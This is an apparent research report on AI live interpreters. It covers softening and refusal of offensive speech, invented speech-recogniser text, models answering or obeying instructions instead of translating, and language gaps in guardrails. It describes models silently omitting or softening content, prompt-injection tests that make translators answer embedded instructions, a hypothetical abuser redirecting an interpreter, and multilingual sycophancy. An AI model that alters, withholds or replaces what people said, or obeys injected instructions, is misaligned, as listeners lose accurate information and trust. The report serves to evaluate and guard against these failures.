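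These rates suggest that a model will rarely refuse to translate a question about a parcel. Refusals are a greater concern for police forces because they cluster around violence and sex, which many police interviews cover. A product could translate thousands of routine conversations without trouble and then fail when a victim describes an assault.

### How much do models soften?

The clearest measurement of softening comes from a study without translation. In *What's Taboo for You?*, Ferrara, Picascia and colleagues (2025) collected 23,347 English sentences from the web that contained slurs, obscenities and other informal expressions. They asked GPT-4o-mini, a small OpenAI model from 2024, to paraphrase each sentence three times. They did not ask it to make the language more polite.

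Ten native English speakers with a background in linguistics then sorted a sample of the originals and paraphrases into four classes: formal or polite, informal, derogatory, and taboo. They did not know which sentences were paraphrases. Only 15.6% of the taboo sentences stayed taboo after paraphrasing, and 51.6% became informal. Of the derogatory sentences, 37.9% stayed derogatory and 58.9% became informal or polite. One greeting that used an anti-gay slur became "Hello, individual".

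If the raters had just been inconsistent, about as many sentences should have become ruder as became milder, but a statistical test showed that the shift was far too lopsided for that. The model refused only 232 of 70,041 paraphrases (about 0.3%), so anyone who counted only refusals would have concluded that it had almost no trouble with offensive language.

A translator would probably soften language less than a model asked to paraphrase, because paraphrasing calls for different words, while a translator is supposed to match the original and can often use an equivalent insult in the other language. The study is good evidence that a model can soften language without being told to, but the 15.6% figure is a poor guide to how many insults would remain in a live translation.

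Nishimwe and colleagues found that, by default, Google's Gemma 2 9B tended to replace swear words with milder ones when translating social media posts, though they gave examples rather than a rate. One French writer used a vulgar phrase for an annoying start to the day, which a human translator rendered as "a pain in the ass of a wake-up". Gemma wrote "a rough awakening". When the researchers told it to keep profanity, it wrote "a shitty wake-up", which is much closer in tone.

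The instruction did not always help. In one English post, the writer warned people not to "fuck with" America. By default, Gemma translated this into German as a request not to disturb America. With the instruction, it used a literal German verb for sex, while the human translator had used an ordinary German phrase for picking a fight. The instruction also sometimes made the model add swear words that were not in the original. For a customer on a complaint call, an added obscenity could be worse than a missing one.

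Newer models may refuse less but leave more out. *Longitudinal Monitoring of LLM Content Moderation of Social Issues* (2025) found that chat models increasingly replaced open refusals with answers that looked helpful but did not do what the user had asked. Some gave a neutral summary instead of the text. Others removed the problematic parts, which was most common in GPT-5's answers. The study covered chatbots, not interpreters, but it gives buyers a reason to be careful with falling refusal rates, because a model that no longer refuses may be skipping the difficult parts instead of translating them.

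### Why softening is hard to measure

Wuhrmann and colleagues also tried to count softened translations in the Swiss benchmark, but dropped the measure because their three model judges did not agree. The judges' agreement score was about 0.98 for refusals but only 0.05 for softening in translations, barely better than chance. Each judge flagged very few translations as softened, and mostly different ones. The models may have softened very little, or the judges may have missed it.

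Automatic checks can also reject accurate translations. *HaloGuard 1.0* used a language model to reject translations that made harmful text milder. In a trial with Amharic, the model rejected 29 of 30 translations that other checks, including a manual review, had found accurate. The developers switched the check off for Amharic and similar languages. A live interpreter that used such a check would keep interrupting people whose words it had translated correctly.

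Standard translation scores don't help much either. In the bad-morning example, a widely used automatic measure gave Gemma's mild version 72.7 and its vulgar version 73.0. Nishimwe and colleagues treat a gap that small as meaningless, although any French speaker would notice the difference in tone.

Insults without swear words are even harder. *Toxicity-Aware Few-Shot Prompting for Low-Resource Singlish Translation* (2025) presents a method for preserving harmful expressions when translating Singlish, the informal English of Singapore. The method relies partly on human reviewers, and the paper notes that insults which depend on context are difficult to detect and may be lost in translation. For example, "I know where your children go to school" contains no offensive words but can be a serious threat. A translation that made it sound like small talk would probably pass any check based on offensive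 words.

### When the translation adds an insult

Translation systems also make the opposite mistake of adding offensive language that was not in the original. Costa-jussà, Dale and colleagues (2023) call this "added toxicity" in *Added Toxicity Mitigation at Inference Time for Multimodal and Massively Multilingual Translation*. They tested SeamlessM4T, Meta's speech and text translation model. It translated "I'm a stocky girl" into Spanish as "I'm a stupid girl", and "a yuppie guy" into Italian as "a stupid guy". Apparently, the model had not learned the less common word in each phrase.

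If a mistranslation offends the listener, the speaker may never find out why. Mistranslations can also have much worse consequences, as when Israeli police arrested a Palestinian worker after Facebook translated his "good morning" as "attack them".

Costa-jussà and colleagues built a filter called MinTox to remove offensive words that a system adds in translation. The system first translates as usual, and the filter checks the translation against a list of offensive terms. If it finds one, it checks the original too. If the original is also offensive, the filter leaves the translation alone, because the speaker may have meant to be rude. If the original is clean, the system translates the sentence again with the offensive word banned.

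The filter removed between 83% and 93% of the added toxicity from written translations of speech, depending on the test, but only 24% to 50% from spoken translations. The filter works on text, which SeamlessM4T then has to convert to speech. The researchers also had to transcribe the spoken output to check it, so transcription may have caused some of the remaining errors. The lower figures are the relevant ones for a live interpreter, though the model is now three years old.

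This filter is meant to stop a translator from adding insults, but it preserves what the speaker said only if the word lists in both languages are good. The Spanish words it flagged included ordinary terms for breasts, penis and semen. If a patient used an English word for one of these that was missing from the English list, the filter could ban the correct Spanish word as an error, which would soften what the patient said. It could do the same to a slur that a witness quoted accurately.

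Recent systems seem to rarely add toxic language that wasn't in the original. *Omnilingual MT* (2026) compared four translation models across 207 languages and found that the highest rate of translations flagged for added toxicity was 1.10%, for Meta's older NLLB-200 model when translating into English. But the test used harmless sentences, which the researchers say may seldom trigger the problem. The test also couldn't detect softening, because harmless sentences contain nothing to soften.

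### Do human interpreters soften too?

Human interpreters also change how speakers sound. The linguist Susan Berk-Seligson recorded Spanish interpreters in American courts for *The Bilingual Courtroom* (1990) and found that they often made a speaker sound more or less polite or forceful. In one of her experiments, mock jurors thought better of a witness when the interpreter's English included polite words such as "sir". Such small changes could affect whether a jury believes someone.

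The professional codes for medical and court interpreters forbid such changes, even when the language is offensive. Translators of social media posts often work under similar instructions. Nishimwe and colleagues compared the guidelines behind four collections of translated posts. The guidelines differed on slang, capital letters and hashtags, but all four included an instruction to translate open swearing as swearing.

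A human interpreter who softens a remark out of embarrassment can explain it afterwards and may behave differently the next day, whereas a model's habits can affect every conversation a product handles. However, a company can test a model with a hundred insults before using it, which would be difficult with a whole staff of interpreters.

### Should an interpreter ever alter or withhold speech?

The main argument for translating everything is that listeners need the original force of the words to make good decisions. Nishimwe and colleagues give an example in which a joke about having "killed myself" over a boring football match becomes "harmed myself". That change is harmless, but if a patient says, "I want to kill myself," and a doctor hears, "I want to harm myself," the doctor may misjudge the risk of suicide. Similarly, a slur can be evidence that an assault was a hate crime, and "an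 offensive word" is much weaker evidence than the slur itself.

An interpreter that softens what a speaker said makes a decision that belongs to the people talking. A man who insults a nurse is responsible for his words, and the nurse can decide whether to ignore him, answer him or call security, but not if she hears only a polite version.

Filters may also treat some speakers less fairly than others. *A Survey of Toxicity Detection and Mitigation Strategies for Multilingual Language Models* (2026) warns that current methods for removing offensive language can also suppress legitimate dialect, mixed-language speech and words people use about their own identity. If a gay patient describes himself with a word that others use as an insult, the interpreter might replace the word or refuse to translate him at all.

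There are also reasons to protect the listener. A call-centre worker who speaks no Polish understands a Polish caller's sexually abusive remarks only because the interpreter translates them, and her employer has good reason to spare staff from hearing that all day. People can also use an interpreter to do harm, for example to threaten a worker whose passport they have taken, and a developer may not want its product to help them. Wuhrmann and colleagues want courts to have models that don't refuse, but they accept that refusing such material is expected behaviour in ordinary use outside criminal law.

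Softening speech without telling the listener serves neither aim well. The worker whose passport has gone needs to know that the man is threatening her, and a milder translation could keep her from seeking help. The call-centre agent is better off if the system tells her the caller was abusive and lets her choose whether to hear the words. She could then end the call or ask a supervisor to take over, while the recording keeps the original words. In customer service, masking abuse seems reasonable if the listener has chosen it and can tell when it happens.

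Softening is harder to justify in a clinic, a police interview or a court, where the listener may most need the unpleasant detail. A warning before a distressing answer could still be useful there, as long as everyone knows that the warning comes from the interpreter and the full answer follows.

Threats are the hardest case for refusal, because an interpreter that processes one sentence at a time may be unable to distinguish a man threatening a woman from the woman reporting his words to the police. Either could say "I'll kill you if you leave." If the system refuses to translate both, it fails the woman when she asks for help. If it translates both, it will sometimes deliver a real threat, but the listener will at least know she is in danger.

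## When does the interpreter add words of its own or answer for a speaker?

A live AI interpreter can say things that nobody in the conversation said. Its speech recogniser may write words when nobody is speaking. Its language model may answer a question instead of translating it, follow an instruction meant for the other person, or tidy up a hesitant sentence. The evidence is strongest for words added when nobody is speaking. In tests from 2026, the widely used recogniser Whisper wrote text for 21% to 76% of recordings without speech, depending on the kind of noise. Some newer services wrote nothing for such recordings in a small test. Listeners usually can't tell when a sentence has been added, because it comes in the same voice as the translations and so seems to come from the other person.

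### Words from silence and noise

Whisper is a speech recogniser that OpenAI released for free. Zolkepli (2026), in *How to Reduce Whisper Hallucination*, explains that it generates text much as a language model does and has trouble leaving the transcript blank. When the audio contains little information, it writes stock phrases such as "thank you for watching".

A developer using OpenAI's live voice service reported in *Follow-up Inquiry on Realtime API Issues in AI Interviewer Implementation* that the service sometimes transcribed coughs and sighs as "Hello" or "OK". Suppose an interpreter made the same error when a doctor asked a patient to agree to an operation and the patient only sighed. The doctor would hear "OK" in her own language and could take it as consent. The patient would hear a foreign word and might assume the interpreter was still translating an earlier sentence.

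In 2024, Koenecke and colleagues ran Whisper on more than 13,000 clips from AphasiaBank, a collection of recordings for research on aphasia, a language disorder. According to Zolkepli, about 1% of the transcripts contained whole phrases or sentences that nobody had said. Of these invented passages, 38% were harmful, for example because they added violence or implied false authority. Whisper invented more text for speakers who paused for longer. If the 1% rate held for each turn of a conversation, a consultation of 100 turns would have about one turn with invented text.

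Later tests mostly used recordings with no speech, so their rates are much higher and less informative about ordinary conversation. *Investigation of Whisper ASR Hallucinations Induced by Non-Speech Audio* (2025) reports invented text in 40.3% of 301,317 runs. Whisper has a built-in filter that discards text when it estimates that nobody spoke. Abbasihafshejani and Jadliwala left this filter on in *Reducing Hallucinated Transcripts in Whisper via Hallucination Space Projection* (2026) and still got text for 44% of clips in a collection of everyday sounds, 76% in one of city noise and 21% in a third.

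Other recent recognisers also invent text from noise. *Whisper-Aware LLM* (2026) reports that Qwen3-ASR and Seed-ASR did this for 25.2% of noise recordings, and FunASR for 29.3%. The researchers selected these recordings for the test, so everyday background noise may cause fewer errors.

In *Beyond Word Error Rate*, Mansoor, Bhatti and colleagues (2026) got more encouraging results when they tested dictation services in October and November 2026. OpenAI's older service, Whisper-1, wrote text for all ten clips that contained no speech, mostly "you" and "Thank you for watching." Two newer OpenAI services, GPT-Realtime-Whisper and GPT-Live-Transcribe, wrote nothing for any of them. But a recogniser that invents text for a quarter of such clips would still have about a 6% chance (0.75¹⁰) of writing nothing for all ten.

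Invented text can also replace real speech. Mansoor and colleagues ran their own copy of Whisper, and on two short Spanish clips it omitted everything the speaker said and wrote a stock phrase such as "Muchas gracias" instead. If this happened while a patient was describing a side effect, the doctor would hear a thank-you instead of the description.

### Filters that also remove real speech

Developers often put a voice activity detector in front of the recogniser, a small program that decides whether audio contains speech and can drop the rest. Mansoor and colleagues found that a detector called Silero stopped their copy of Whisper from producing any text on the ten clips without speech. But it also dropped speech when the speaker whispered. The error rate on whispered English rose from 10.1% to 51.4%, mostly because of missing words.

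Another detector, TEN, kept the error rate on whispered speech at 10.7%, though Whisper still produced text for two of the ten clips. The difference also appeared in recordings of 107 people whispering, where the error rate was 38.3% with Silero, 14.4% with TEN and 11.5% when no audio was dropped. A woman who whispers to a police officer so that her partner won't hear could therefore lose much of her account if the interpreter uses a poorly chosen detector.

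Retraining the recogniser has a similar drawback. Zolkepli tested a Malaysian version of Whisper that its developers had trained on recordings without speech. This version wrote words for 16.7% of silent clips, compared with 61.9% for the standard model. However, it recovered only 41.1% of spoken phrases, compared with 69.8%, and it wrote nothing for 58% of clips with repeated speech. An interpreter built on it might leave out a patient's "no, no, no".

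Zolkepli's solution was to train Whisper on silence and on clips in which a synthetic voice actually says phrases like "thank you for watching". The best version wrote words for only one of the 42 silent clips and recovered 82.7% of the spoken phrases. But its average character error rate across 58 languages rose from 30.5% to 39.8%, so a clinic with patients from many countries might be worse off using it.

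Abbasihafshejani and Jadliwala changed Whisper's internal calculations instead of retraining it. Their method cut invented text from 31.3% to 3.7% on average but wrongly rejected between 0.4% and 10% of real speech, depending on the model and the recordings. They suggest flagging doubtful audio for review instead of discarding it. A live interpreter could ask the speaker to repeat the sentence, which takes a few seconds but avoids leaving out speech without anyone noticing.

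### Answering a question instead of translating it

Suppose a patient asks, "Can I drink alcohol with these tablets?" and the interpreter answers, "It's best to avoid it," instead of translating the question. The patient will think the doctor said so if the answer is in the patient's language, and the doctor will think the patient already knows if it is in the doctor's. The advice sounds sensible, so neither has much reason to ask again. Untrained human interpreters in the California clinic study also answered questions themselves.

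General-purpose language models are prone to adding words or answering for a speaker because their developers train them to be helpful assistants. In *OpenAI_RealTime_Questions*, a developer building a phone translator for two callers reported that the model sometimes slipped into "conversational mode" instead of translating, which caused a lot of confusion. The developer didn't say how often this happened.

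The best available figures come from written translation. In *A test suite of prompt injection attacks for LLM-based machine translation*, Miceli-Barone and Sun (2024) gave general-knowledge questions to many translation systems and had a language model judge whether each output was a translation or an answer. They also counted how many outputs ended in a question mark, as a translated question normally does. In a second test, they preceded each question with an instruction to answer it.

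| Type of system | Plain question: judged an answer | Plain question: no final question mark | With an instruction: judged an answer | With an instruction: no final question mark |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| General-purpose language models | 6% | 2% | 46% | 38% |
| Language models trained further to translate | 6% | 2% | 26% | 5% |
| Online translation services | 7% | 0% | 14% | 6% |

The 6% figure for plain questions is probably too high. The model judge counted 7% of the online services' outputs as answers, but nearly all of these outputs ended in a question mark, so most were probably translations that the judge misread. By the question-mark count, general-purpose models answered at most about 2% of plain questions.

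Even a 2% rate would matter in a medical history, which consists largely of questions. In a consultation with 50 questions, the interpreter would answer about one itself. But the models in this test date from 2024, and they translated isolated written questions after seeing a few examples. A voice model in a long conversation could do better or worse.

### Following an instruction meant for the other person

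An interpreter should translate the instructions that speakers give each other. Suppose a doctor is checking an elderly patient's memory and says, "Count down from 100 in sevens." A model that follows the instruction itself would say "93, 86, 79" in the patient's language. The patient might repeat those numbers, and the doctor would then record a good result even though the patient hadn't done the subtraction.

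Miceli-Barone and Sun found that general-purpose models were the most likely to obey an instruction in the text. A language model acting as judge counted 46% of their outputs as answers, and 38% lacked the final question mark. The judge also counted 26% of outputs from models trained further to translate as answers, but this figure seems too high because only 5% of those outputs lacked the question mark. Translation training may therefore prevent this failure better than the judge's figures suggest.

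The protection also depends on how the instruction is presented. When the researchers made it look like the start of a new task, the judge classified 39% of general-purpose models' outputs as answers rather than translations, compared with 31% for translation-trained models and 32% for online services. These rates measure how often deliberate manipulation worked on 2024 systems, not how often a doctor's ordinary request would cause the same error.

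Someone could also exploit this weakness. For example, a controlling relative could instruct the AI interpreter, in a language the doctor doesn't understand, to change what it says to her. A human interpreter would recognise this and could tell the doctor. An AI interpreter that followed the instruction would give her a fluent sentence with no sign that anyone had interfered.

### Tidying up what a speaker said

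Some systems, including LingualAI, the medical app from Houston, edit the transcript before they translate it. Singh and colleagues call the edited text "clinically refined" and warn that errors may arise at this step, especially when a term is ambiguous or depends on context.

The researchers found no harm from tidying speech before translation, but the actors read from scripts, and the researchers did not compare the app with a version that skipped this step. The test therefore can't show how the step would affect a patient who says, "I took it, well, I think I took it, on Monday." Changing this to "I took it on Monday" makes it easier to translate but removes the doubt that should make a doctor check.

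Dictation services offer similar editing as an option. Mansoor and colleagues tested one in Google's Gemini transcription service, a setting called Smart that removes filler words, repeats and false starts. Smart cut the error rate from 6.9% to 3.9% when they scored the transcripts against the script a reader was supposed to follow. When they scored against what the reader actually said, the error rate was slightly higher with Smart (4.6%) than without it (3.7%), though that difference could be chance.

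Someone dictating an email wants the message they meant to send, so an edited script is the right standard. A police interview needs the speaker's actual words. If a witness says, "He had a knife, no, a phone," the correction may be important evidence, but an edited transcript could keep only the phone and still sound natural to the officer.

Editing can also make errors much more common in some kinds of speech. A clean-up option from ElevenLabs lowered the error rate in quiet English from 12.8% to 5.1% but raised it in Saudi Arabic from 34.8% to 66.0%. Gemini and ElevenLabs both leave clean-up off by default. An interpreting company that turns it on for smoother translations should test it in every language it offers.

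### Using a model that only translates

The most direct way to stop an interpreter from chatting is to use a model that can only translate. OpenAI's developer guide *Realtime translation* describes a translation model that is separate from the company's general voice model. In a translation session, the model "acts as an interpreter" and translates continuously instead of waiting for its turn to reply. This should make it less likely to answer questions, but OpenAI doesn't report how often it does. The guide also tells developers to keep sending audio during pauses, so the model still has to handle silence correctly.

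This choice has drawbacks. In *Seeking guidance on building a low-latency AI-powered simultaneous interpretation platform*, victor, a developer of conference software, praised the translation model's quality and speed but couldn't give it instructions or a list of special terms. The developer found that the general model used the list but was less fluent, often paused and behaved "more like a conversational assistant". A hospital with its own list of drug names for the interpreter to use might face the same choice.

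Users also can't tell the translation model that a speaker is talking to a frightened child or a grieving widow, although such context helped the language models in Haznitrama and Oh's tests. OpenAI's translation model launched with only 13 output languages.

A translation-only model can still confuse people about who is speaking. In *Bidirectional Realtime Translation translates single utterance into multiple languages*, a developer reported that one English sentence spoken on speakerphone came out in German and English at the same time. The English speaker could mistake the repeated sentence for the other person's reply. OpenAI advises developers to keep each speaker's audio separate, which is easy on a phone call but much harder when both people share one phone on a clinic desk.

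### Giving the model strict instructions

Developers who use a general-purpose model can tell it to translate and do nothing else. The prompt that *MDER-DR* (2026) uses to translate question-answer pairs forbids the model to answer the question and repeats the rule in capitals. The prompt in *Language Shapes Instruction Hierarchy Compliance in Multilingual LLMs* (2026) tells the model to treat the source purely as text to translate.

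Such rules are easy to add, but they don't guarantee how the model will behave. OpenAI's *Realtime prompting guide* warns that "small wording changes can make or break behavior". In one of its examples, replacing "inaudible" with "unintelligible" improved how the model handled unclear audio. A company would therefore need to retest its instructions after every change to the wording or the model.

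A prompt that tells the model never to add anything also prevents it from saying that it missed a word or asking which of two drugs the patient meant, as a professional interpreter would. A safer prompt would allow a few fixed questions, but listeners would need to know that the interpreter is the one asking.

### Marking the interpreter's own words

An AI interpreter could mark its own questions, as medical interpreters must, by starting with "This is the interpreter" or using a different voice. It would have to say this in both languages, which would slow the conversation, but it would keep a patient from mistaking the interpreter's confusion for the doctor's.

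This matters more with general voice models because they can add phrases of their own. OpenAI promotes GPT-Realtime-2's ability to say phrases such as "I'm having trouble with that right now", and developers can have it say "let me check that" before it answers. These phrases are helpful when the model is an assistant, but if it is interpreting for a doctor, the patient could take the first to mean that the doctor can't treat them and the second as the doctor's promise to look something up.

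An interpreting system can label its own words only if it can identify them. When a speech recogniser transcribes a cough as "OK", the later steps process it as the patient's speech and have no basis for labelling it. OpenAI requires developers to make clear to users that they are dealing with AI, but a notice at the start of a call would not help the doctor tell which "OK" came from the patient.

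## Why do errors and safety behaviour differ from one language or accent to another?

An interpreter may treat two speakers unequally because the model translates one language less accurately, the speech recogniser makes more errors with one person's accent, or the guardrails respond differently to the same content in another language. Each problem needs a different fix. Recent language models seem to have narrowed the translation gap for formal medical documents, though professional translators found large gaps in older software. Speech recognisers tested in 2026 still had trouble with accents. Some models' guardrails are weakest in rare languages and others' are weakest in English, but nearly all of the evidence on guardrails comes from chat assistants.

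### Medical documents in eight languages

A language is low-resource when little text or recorded speech is available for training models. Models have usually translated these languages worse because they had fewer examples to learn from. Anyaegbuna, Perez Guerrero and colleagues (2026), in *Multi-Method Validation of Large Language Model Medical Translation*, tested whether this was still true of four models from late 2025: GPT-5.1, Claude Opus 4.5, Gemini 3 Pro and Kimi K2.

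Each model translated 22 English leaflets about vaccines and cancer into eight languages. The researchers sorted the languages by their share of Common Crawl, an archive of web pages that developers use to train models. Spanish, Chinese, Russian and Vietnamese each made up more than 1% of the archive, Korean and Arabic between 0.1% and 1%, and Tagalog and Haitian Creole less than 0.1%.

The models then translated their own output back into English without seeing the originals, and software scored how closely the meaning matched the originals, from 0 to 1. The low-resource languages averaged 0.952 and the high-resource ones 0.948. The difference was not statistically significant (p = 0.066), though the researchers note that this doesn't prove the models handle both groups equally well.

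A model might undo its own mistakes when it translates back, so the researchers also had other models do the back-translation, and the scores barely changed. A bigger problem is that this kind of score can miss a wrong dose or a lost "not", as Anyaegbuna and colleagues acknowledge. Professional translations of the leaflets scored 0.92 to 0.94 on the same test, below Claude's average of 0.987. Claude may have translated better, but the test may also favour translations that follow the English closely, because they are easy to reverse.

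Another measure did show a gap. When software compared the models' translations directly with the professional ones, the high-resource languages scored 0.879 and the low-resource ones 0.837. The researchers think the models conveyed the same meaning in different words, but no bilingual person checked this.

The results are weak evidence of how well models would interpret for a patient describing symptoms aloud, because the leaflets were polished public documents that the models may have seen in training, and the models translated them only out of English. The type of text also mattered much more than the amount of training data, with cancer leaflets averaging 0.984 and vaccine leaflets 0.919.

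### What professional translators found

Martos, Fields and colleagues (2025), in *Accuracy of Artificial Intelligence vs Professionally Translated Discharge Instructions*, split 34 sets of discharge instructions that Seattle Children's Hospital had given to families into 148 sections. Professional translators graded a software translation and a human translation of each section without knowing which was which. The table shows how many sections had an error that could harm the patient or impair or delay care.

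| Language | Software | Human translators |
|---|---|---|
| Spanish | 7% | 7% |
| Vietnamese | 41% | 14% |
| Simplified Chinese | 52% | 20% |
| Somali | 92% | 13% |

The software was Microsoft's Azure AI Translator, a dedicated translation model. The hospital had also considered a large language model but worried that it would invent content. The two studies used different systems, texts and ways of checking, so they don't directly contradict each other. If the hospital had used one of the late-2025 language models, the Somali figure might have been much lower.

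The Chinese result shows that the amount of training data is only part of the explanation, since Chinese is one of the best-represented languages online. Martos and colleagues note that translation software tends to perform poorly between languages whose grammars differ as much as those of English and Chinese. Kokorelias and colleagues describe another study of discharge instructions, in which ChatGPT-4 and Google Translate each translated more than 90% of Chinese sentences correctly, compared with about 89% and 80% of Russian sentences, respectively. They attribute the difference to the complexity of Russian.

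The choice of tool can also matter more in one language than in another. In *Assessment of Artificial Intelligence-based Translation Tools for Emergency Department Discharge Instructions*, Wu, Mackey and colleagues (2026) compared ChatGPT-4, Microsoft Copilot and Google Translate as they were in September 2024. In Albanian, professional translators gave ChatGPT-4 an average of 3.75 out of 5 and Google Translate 3.19. In Portuguese and Vietnamese, the tools did about equally well. The study used only four sets of instructions, so it could easily have missed smaller differences.

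*Labadain-MedQA* (2026) had raters compare 100 medical texts in Tetun, a very small language of Timor-Leste, and they still preferred human translations to a language model's. The human translations averaged 4.53 for medical accuracy and the model's averaged 4.18, with a wider gap for fluency (4.33 against 3.86). For live speech, the closest evidence is still the Georgia State test of Google Translate, which found clinically significant errors in 42.9% of passages in four less common languages and 14.3% in Spanish and Vietnamese.

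### When the recogniser mishears an accent

A model can translate English well and still fail an English speaker from Chennai or Lagos because the speech recogniser transcribes their words incorrectly. *How to Evaluate Speech Translation with Source-Aware Neural MT Metrics* (2025) cites a recogniser that got 1% to 3% of words wrong in clearly read English but more than 30% in a test with 40 English accents.

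*Do LLM Decoders Listen Fairly?* (Ginjala, Fosler-Lussier and colleagues, 2026) tested nine freely available speech recognisers on about 43,000 English recordings. All nine made the most errors on Indian and African accents. Qwen3-ASR-1.7B, whose accuracy varied least across accents, had error rates between 4.4% and 8.0%. Whisper-large-v3 had an error rate of 19.0% on Indian accents, slightly worse than the much smaller Whisper-small.

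About half of Whisper-large-v3's errors on Indian accents were words nobody had said. The model added 9.62 words for every 100 spoken, compared with 0.96 for American accents. Most additions were repeated phrases or small grammatical words, but about 9% changed the meaning. In one recording, "grow sea monkeys" became "go and see what happens".

In another set of recordings, Americans of different ethnicities read the same sentences, so differences in vocabulary could not affect the results. Every recogniser made the most errors with Black speakers. Of the nine systems, Qwen3-ASR-1.7B had the lowest error rate for Black speakers, at 8.5%, but that was still three times its rate for White speakers (2.8%). A company that compares only the gaps between groups could choose a recogniser that is worse for everyone.

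Background noise and pauses can widen these gaps. When Ginjala and colleagues added moderate noise, Qwen3-ASR-1.7B's error rate rose from 7.8% to 11.3% for Indian accents but fell slightly for Canadian ones. Adding a stretch of silence roughly quadrupled Whisper-small's error rate for African accents but hardly changed it for Canadian ones. A test in a quiet room could therefore miss errors that occur when a patient hesitates in a busy emergency department.

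One suspected cause is that some systems compress the audio so much that they lose the fine detail needed to understand an accent. Among three recognisers of similar size, the one that compressed the audio most also had the widest accent gap. But these recognisers also differed in other ways, so compression may not be the cause.

Many recognition errors follow a pattern. *PiDA* (2026), a study of Vietnamese speech translation, found that most wrong words came from regular confusions between similar sounds, and that these errors made the translation worse. If a recogniser mistakes a patient's "can't" for "can", repeating "I can't take aspirin" may produce the same mistake, so saying "Aspirin makes me ill" would be safer.

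Dialects can cause even bigger problems. Papi and colleagues used recordings of people reading the same passages in Standard Mandarin and in their own regional dialect. Cascades' scores for translation into English were 32% to 49% lower for the dialects, while the scores of language models that take in audio directly were 14% to 28% lower. Direct models may lose less because they still receive the sound. A small drop doesn't always mean that a model translates well, though. One specialised speech model's scores fell by only 1.8%, but it translated poorly in most of the tests.

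A product that supports "Chinese" or "Arabic" may still fail many people who speak those languages. Anyaegbuna and colleagues warn that their Arabic results may not apply to the dialects most Arabic-speaking patients in the US speak, such as Moroccan or Egyptian. Accent may also help explain why Attanasio and colleagues found worse translations of English spoken by Hindi speakers.

### How guardrails vary between languages

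Zhang, Patel and colleagues (2026) found in *Why Do Safety Guardrails Degrade Across Languages?* that some models, but not all, have weaker guardrails in languages with little training data. One would expect this weakness because developers do most of their safety training in English. The study used 315 prompts, most of them asking for something harmful, in ten languages. The researchers sent each prompt in each language ten times to each of 61 configurations (a model with a particular setting for how random its answers are) of models from five companies, and collected 1.9 million answers. GPT-5.2 judged whether each answer was safe, and in a sample it agreed with human judges at least 93% of the time.

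The GPT models were often least safe in Swahili or Javanese. But 22 of the 61 configurations were least safe in English, including all those from the Grok and DeepSeek families. Grok gave unsafe answers to 22.0% of English prompts and 12.3% of Bengali ones. Many of the 22 were the same model at different settings, so they are weaker evidence than 22 separate models would be. With a second set of prompts, a similar number of configurations were least safe in English, but more of them were GPT and fewer were Grok, so which models are least safe in English also depends on the content of the prompts.

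A model can fail more often in Thai because it is less cautious in Thai, because Thai makes every prompt harder to judge, or because one prompt has a bad translation. Zhang and colleagues separated these possibilities with a formula borrowed from exam design:

P(safe answer) = σ(α × [(θ + δ) − (β + γ + τ)])

Here θ is how safe the model is in general, and δ is how much safer or less safe it is in that language. β is how hard the prompt is in English, γ is how much harder the language makes all prompts, and τ is how much harder it makes this particular prompt. α is how well the prompt separates safe models from unsafe ones, and σ turns the result into a probability. If a model handles most Thai prompts well but fails one it handles in English, that prompt has a high τ in Thai.

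Native speakers checked 945 prompts in Chinese, Thai and Bengali and found noticeable translation problems in 11%, but translation quality explained only about 1% of the variation in τ. Among the prompts with the most extreme τ, Zhang and colleagues identified six serious mistranslations, one of which changed hot-wiring a car to warming it. Bad translation therefore seems to explain some of the most extreme results but little of the overall pattern. If a translator made every prompt in one language slightly vaguer, this comparison could miss it, because the change would affect γ instead of τ.

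*HealMed* (2026), which tests models on medical questions in nine languages, found that they performed differently on machine-translated questions than on questions that experts had reviewed. Poor translation of a test can therefore make a model look worse, or just different, in a language it handles well.

Some well-translated prompts also worked differently in another culture. Native speakers reviewed 30 perfectly translated prompts with extreme τ and found a cultural mismatch in 12. Some referred to things like American social security numbers, and others sounded less threatening in the new language. An interpreter could face the same problem if a frightening threat sounds harmless in translation.

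### Failing to recognise harm or failing to act on it

A model that answers a harmful request in Amharic may have failed to detect the harm, or detected it but failed to refuse. *Low-Resource Safety Failures Are Action Failures, Not Representation Failures* (Aziz, Hanif and Koto, 2026) examines the internals of three small open models to distinguish these two cases. The models refused 87.9% of harmful prompts in high-resource languages but only 43.9% in low-resource ones.

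The researchers compared the models' internal activity on harmful and harmless prompts in ten high-resource languages and used the average difference as a harm signal. The signal was weaker in low-resource languages, but it still separated harmful from harmless prompts, even where the models rarely refused. Strengthening it made the models refuse more often, and removing it in high-resource languages made them refuse much less.

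This suggests that the models often had the information they needed but did not use it. If so, developers may not have to teach them about harm again in every language. Using 32 harmful and 32 harmless examples in each low-resource language, Aziz and colleagues raised the refusal rate for harmful prompts to 67.2%, while the rate for harmless prompts rose only from 9.8% to 12.7%.

*The Illusion of Cross-Lingual Safety in Low-Resource Languages* (Oppong, Sahil and colleagues, 2026) found much less of the English signal in Twi, Hausa, Amharic and Swahili. Less than 10% of it remained in nearly every combination of model and language. The exception was Swahili in one Llama model, where about 27% remained.

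A weak signal can still separate two groups of prompts, so both results could be right. But Oppong and colleagues found that in two models, the English signal pointed slightly the wrong way for prompts translated literally into Amharic, which is harder to reconcile with Aziz and colleagues' results. Oppong and colleagues derived their signal from English alone and used different prompts, which may explain the disagreement. Both studies used models with no more than 9 billion parameters, so neither shows what happens inside the leading models of late 2026.

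Like refusals, sycophancy varies by language. In *Sycophancy as a Multilingual Alignment Failure*, Shah, Singh and colleagues (2026) tested whether six open models preferred to agree with a user's opinion even when it was false or harmful. Agreement was 11 to 36 percentage points more common in languages nearly absent from training, such as Khmer and Lao, than in high-resource ones. It was also more common in languages whose words the models split into many small pieces. Two models had almost no gap in the low-resource languages their developers focused on, which suggests that better training can fix the problem.

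### Unequal treatment in one conversation

All these guardrail studies tested chat assistants, which decide whether to help with a request. A model acting as an interpreter is given other people's words and told to translate them, so it may behave differently. The claim that two people in one interpreted conversation would get different treatment is therefore an inference. The Swiss court study supports it, since refusals and warnings depended on the language the model was translating into. In the eight-language medical study, a content filter blocked two of Kimi K2's 176 planned translations. Judging by the paper's counts, these were into Arabic and Tagalog, but two cases are too few to show a pattern.

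Suppose an employer who speaks English threatens a domestic worker who speaks Amharic, and a model is interpreting. If the model's guardrails are stronger in English, it might soften his threat but translate her angry reply in full. She wouldn't know how much danger she was in, and a police officer who later read only the Amharic side of the transcript would see a mild remark followed by an outburst. A model whose guardrails are weaker in English might instead translate his threat in full and soften her reply.

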